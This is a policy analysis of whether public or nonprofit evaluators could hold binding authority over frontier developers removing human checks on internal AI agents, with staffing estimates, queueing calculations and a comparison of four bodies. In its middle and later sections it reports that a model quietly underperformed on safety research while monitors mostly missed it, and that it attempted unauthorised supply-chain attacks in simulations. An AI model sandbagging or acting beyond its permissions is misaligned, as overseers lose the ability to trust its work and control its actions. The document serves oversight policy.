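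## Judging whether an evaluator could hold binding authority over AI autonomy

As of early December 2026, no law in force clearly lets an evaluator stop a frontier developer from removing human checks on the agents it uses internally. Legislators who want to create that power need to know how much work it would involve and whether any existing body could do it well.

### What the law covers

The European Union has the strongest powers. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through the EU AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces the same maximum fine as one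 that refuses access.

These powers reach some internal use. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If a company sold a model in Europe and also let it merge code internally without review, the AI Office could probably ask about both. But the Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could also keep using a model in California after it was withdrawn from the European market.

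Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits from 2028. It resembles California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the Illinois audits also cover internal use, an auditor could report that a company had broken its own rules on internal agents but could not stop the company from loosening them.

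The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June, proposes licensing private "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers comply with the Act and have adequate safeguards. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISSI would license and oversee these auditors, and would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department.

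The draft is ambiguous about AI autonomy inside a company. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed. Removing human review of an internal agent would probably be neither. However, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which can happen without any release. An auditor would therefore have grounds to examine internal safeguards. The auditor would then have to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweighed a risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and competent auditors could easily disagree about that.

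*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a founder of the idea of independent verification, compares such verification to a crash test of the product. The draft defines it more like an audit of the manufacturer, which suits autonomy approvals better because the danger depends on the company's controls as well as its model.

The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, which might displace the Illinois audits before they begin. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate, urging it to keep strong state laws. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would go further by covering internal autonomy directly, but Congress has not passed it.

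The US government can also restrict a model through export controls, which it imposed on frontier AI in 2026 and fully lifted on 30 June. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real but warned that opaque, ad hoc decisions can also do harm. Export controls are a poor tool for autonomy approvals because they govern who may receive a technology, not how freely a company lets its agents act.

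Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. They include the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment, and weak controls on what companies do with models before release. Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI. One was independent verification by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He described the principles as the start of a conversation, and they have no legal force.

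### How many people the work would take

A rough staffing estimate for autonomy approvals needs three assumptions, none of which anyone has measured:

- Six developers each make five important autonomy decisions a year, or 30 in total.
- Each decision takes 12 people 20 working days. Four of them might test the model, four might examine the company's monitoring and permissions, and four might read logs, check their colleagues' work and write the decision.
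- Each person has 220 working days a year for cases, after holidays, illness and training.

The number of full-time staff is then:

decisions × people × days ÷ 220

Thirty decisions would take 30 × 12 × 20 = 7,200 person-days, or about 33 full-time staff. This covers one area of risk, such as an agent sabotaging the company's research. If separate teams also examined cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft of the model, the evaluator would need about 131 staff.

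| Assumptions | Staff for one risk area | Staff for four risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 decisions, 12 people, 20 days | 33 | 131 |
| 10 decisions a year | 11 | 44 |
| 100 decisions a year | 109 | 436 |
| 40 days per decision | 65 | 262 |
| 3 people per decision, only checking the developer's evidence | 8 | 33 |

The number of decisions is the least certain input because it depends on what the law counts as a decision. A company may change an agent's permissions every week. If six developers each needed approval for one change a week, the evaluator would face 312 decisions a year and need 340 staff for a single risk area. A workable law would have to let companies make small changes within set limits without seeking approval, as bank supervisors let banks do with loans.

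Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. On IFP's cost assumptions, 131 posts would cost about $60 million a year, including overhead, contracts and about $4 million for compute, which is less than IFP's $84 million centre. Searching for a 1-in-10,000 behaviour in four settings for each decision would add $18 million, still within the $84 million. On the same assumptions, 33 posts would cost about $15 million, which is all that CAISSI had in fiscal 2026, including its loan.

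### Busy months and changing models

The estimate assumes that decisions arrive evenly through the year, which they probably would not. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Companies are likely to reconsider what their agents are allowed to do when they have a better model, so requests for approval would also come in bursts.

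Suppose ten of the year's 30 decisions arrive in the same month. They would take 2,400 person-days. A staff of 33 would need 73 working days, or more than 14 weeks, to clear them, even if no other work came in. To finish all ten within 20 days, the evaluator would need 120 people if it covered one risk area and 480 if it covered four.

Queues also form without a sudden burst. Imagine that every case must pass through one specialist team, which spends 20 working days on each, and that cases arrive at random. If u is the share of the team's time that cases take up, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before work starts:

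20 × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u)) working days

If a team is busy half the time, developers wait 10 days on average. The average wait rises to 40 days when the team is busy 80% of the time and 90 days at 90%, and it grows without limit as the figure approaches 100%. An evaluator with exactly enough staff for its average workload would therefore fall further and further behind. If it planned for staff to spend only 70% of their time on cases, it would need about 47 people for one risk area or 187 for four. Staff could use the remaining time to build new tests, which the evaluator also needs.

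Frequent model updates could add even more work. Suppose the evaluator has 30 approvals in force, the model behind each changes six times a year, and each recheck takes a quarter of the original effort. The rechecks would take 10,800 person-days a year, or 49 more staff, which is more than the original decisions needed. If the evaluator granted another 30 approvals in the second year and none expired, rechecks would need 98 staff.

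The number of extra staff depends heavily on how the rules are designed. If a company's five approvals all rely on the same model, one recheck could serve all five. With six developers, that would cut the extra staff from 49 to about 10.

### The argument against a final say

The case against giving any current evaluator binding authority has four steps:

1. A body with the final say needs a judgement of its own, independent of the developer's.
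2. To form one, it needs money, people, compute, access, time and freedom to report.
3. No current body has enough of all six.
4. Without them, it would either approve decisions it had not properly checked or become a bottleneck that held up useful work.

If all four are right, legislators should build up an evaluator before giving it the final say.

An evaluator needs independent expertise even if someone else makes the final decision. The Commons committee thinks the government must decide which risks society should accept, because it answers to Parliament. That is a good reason for a minister or regulator to sign the decision, but a minister knows less about frontier models than AISI does and would have to rely on either AISI's assessment or the developer's. If AISI based its assessment on what the developer said, the minister's signature would add accountability but no new knowledge.

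The second step is more open to challenge, because checking evidence takes much less work than producing it. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report without repeating the company's work. If three people could check a developer's evidence instead of the 12 in the estimate, 33 staff could cover all four risk areas.

Reviewers of a developer's evidence see only what the developer recorded and chose to share. They can notice a gap in an argument but may miss a test that the developer ran and left out. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows the risk of relying on a company's own evidence.

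In their January 2026 proposal for frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first is the best of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

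An autonomy approval today would therefore rest partly on the developer's honesty, however many people the evaluator had. A law could make dishonesty riskier through large fines, whistleblower protections and personal liability for executives who sign false statements. These measures would not help if the developer was honestly mistaken about its own model.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, examine how companies use AI internally. An accreditation scheme would set standards for the auditors, and a separate body would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation. They also propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, which is their most useful idea for autonomy approvals. An approval might cover one checkpoint, with named permissions, under a particular monitoring system.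 If the company switched that system off, it would have to restore the human check without waiting for the evaluator to notice.

A related reply is that the developer can bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do. The human check would stay in place until the developer showed that removing it was safe. This would save the evaluator money and compute.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer would not establish what counts as proof. In a June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the framework relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. Until they exist, an evaluator could reject almost any application as unproven or accept almost any as good enough. Under this burden, every staff shortage at the evaluator also delays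 decisions, and companies and ministers will press harder for approval as the queue grows.

Money and staff cannot guarantee that an evaluator will find a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. OpenAI had more of nearly every resource than any evaluator has, apart from independence, and it had full access to the model, its reasoning and its training history. Its monitors still mostly missed the underperformance, and the company could not find the exact cause.

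AISI's directors are similarly cautious about safety methods in general. They wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A well-resourced evaluator could still find many problems, but a legislator should not treat its approval as proof of safety.

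The third step, that current bodies lack several of the resources, is true today, but their weak powers may be part of the reason. A law that required the evaluator's approval could also give it a right of access and fees from developers. A developer that needed a decision would answer questions faster than one cooperating voluntarily.

The EU AI Office is an early test of this reply, with mixed results so far. Its legal powers solve much of the access problem for models on the European market, but the office has struggled to fill posts, and its plan for obtaining compute is unclear. A law can provide access the day it takes effect and fees soon after, but assembling experienced staff takes years. New power also makes the evaluator a more attractive target for political pressure, so it could become less free to report even as its other resources improved.

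AI tools could shorten that wait by letting each evaluator do the work of several people. Agents can already write tests, run them overnight and read thousands of transcripts. If these tools doubled what each person could do, the estimate of 131 staff would fall to about 65.

AI tools may not close the gap between evaluators and developers, because developers use the same tools to speed up their own work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can measure them or assess the risks. An evaluator that became twice as productive would be no closer to keeping up if the number of agents and updates it had to examine also doubled.

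The second is that an evaluator may not be able to trust its tools. The AI agents that METR and Redwood Research used at OpenAI were often unreliable. More worryingly, the GPT-6 Astra finding suggests that a model may quietly do worse work because the task concerns AI safety. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using models from a different developer than the one under test, and by hiding known faults in the material to see how many the tools catch. If a tool found 40 of 50 planted faults, it would probably catch about 80% of similar ones, but the test would reveal little about kinds of faults that nobody had thought to plant.

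An evaluator with a small staff could examine a random third of the decisions in full and check only the paperwork on the rest. The last step of the argument leaves out this option and considers only careless approval or a bottleneck. Ten full reviews a year in four risk areas would take 44 staff, and developers would not know in advance which decisions would be reviewed in full.

Random checks are unsuitable for the most dangerous decisions, such as letting an agent control the systems that train or monitor other models, so an evaluator would need to examine every one. If each of the six developers made one such decision a year, full reviews in four risk areas would take about 26 staff. A veto limited to these decisions is therefore much more realistic than one over all 30 decisions.

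The argument is also much weaker against a power to delay, because finding one fault takes less access and fewer people than making sure there are none. Missing logs, a failed test or a gap in monitoring would justify refusing permission for now. A legislator could reasonably grant a time-limited power to delay while withholding the power of final approval.

Supporters of binding authority can also point out that the current arrangement is worse in one important way, because the developer decides alone and profits from saying yes. Even a small evaluator might catch an obvious mistake. But its approval could reassure boards, insurers and the public more than it should, and the company's own staff could check less carefully because someone else had signed off. Giving the evaluator a narrow power with published conditions carries less of that risk than having it grant general approval.

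### What each body could handle

The table applies the six-resource test to the four bodies. The ratings are judgements, and new funding or a new law could change several of them quickly.

| Resource | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Good for an evaluator | Poor | Unclear | Enough for its present size |
| People | Good | Poor | Few for its powers | Skilled but few |
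| Compute | Good, except for closed models | Poor | Unclear | Depends on developers |
| Access | Deep but voluntary | Voluntary, with government leverage | Legal right, for models on the EU market | Deep but voluntary |
| Time | Sometimes only days | Up to 30 days for some models | Can set deadlines | Usually less than 20 days |
| Freedom to report | Good in practice | Poor | Little tested | Varies by contract |
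| Authority it could bear now | Publish | Advise | Delay | Publish |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the evaluator closest to being ready for more power. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) then reported that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The safeguards were also off in the tests for AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Both models broke into a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no weaknesses. These are difficult tests of the newest models, and AISI published results that OpenAI may not have welcomed.

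AISI could handle the power to delay decisions once Parliament gave it a legal right of access to models and internal records, at least 20 working days for each review, and protection for its reports. With just over 100 technical staff, it could run two reviews at once across four risk areas, but only by stopping almost all its other work. So it would need to limit its reviews to a few of the most dangerous decisions, or hire more people with the money announced in October.

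A British veto would also be limited by jurisdiction, which a larger budget could not fix. The Commons committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could regulate what Google DeepMind does with its agents in London, but it could stop a company in San Francisco from removing a human check there only by threatening the company's access to the British market.

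Most frontier developers are American, so Congress could give CAISI authority over the decisions that matter most. For now, though, CAISI could not use that authority well and should only advise. It has perhaps 20 to 35 posts, no permanent director and no freedom to publish. Even the narrow veto over six decisions a year would take most or all of its staff.

Restoring CAISSI's right to publish should come first, because it would cost almost nothing and would let Congress see the quality of CAISSI's work before giving it more authority. With a permanent director, protection from political interference and a budget close to IFP's $84 million, CAISSI could handle the power to delay. The narrow veto would be reasonable once CAISSI had carried out reviews for a year or two and shown that its findings held up. A veto over all 30 decisions would need about 187 people for casework alone, more than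 the total staff of IFP's equipped centre.

The role in the Great American AI Act draft would suit a smaller CAISSI, because private auditors would do most of the work. If CAISSI repeated three of the 30 reviews each year to check the auditors, it would need about 13 staff to do so. But the auditors would need well over 100 qualified people and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as everyone else. CAISSI would also need to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent through standard contract terms.

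The EU AI Office already has more legal power than it can use with confidence. It could responsibly hold a model back when a developer refused access, withheld documents or ignored an obvious risk, because such cases depend mainly on records and law. Restricting a model based on the office's own tests would be harder to defend until it has more technical staff, reliable access to compute and evaluators it can call on at short notice. To cover autonomy approvals fully, the EU would also have to extend the AI Act to models that companies don't release.

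METR probably understands developers' internal agents better than any other outside body, because it has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and assessed four companies. It could hold the power to publish where its contract lets it decide its own conclusions, but its reports are only advice where a developer can block them. Redactions can weaken even a published report. At the hearing with Burnham, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

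A private nonprofit such as METR should not hold a veto, however good its work, because voters cannot remove its leaders and the public has no say in which risks it accepts. METR could instead become an accredited assessor whose findings a public body must consider, and a serious finding could automatically trigger a short delay while that body decides. METR would first need contracts that give developers no right of approval, tokens that developers could not cut off, and more staff, since its 27 technical employees could handle only two 12-person reviews at a time.
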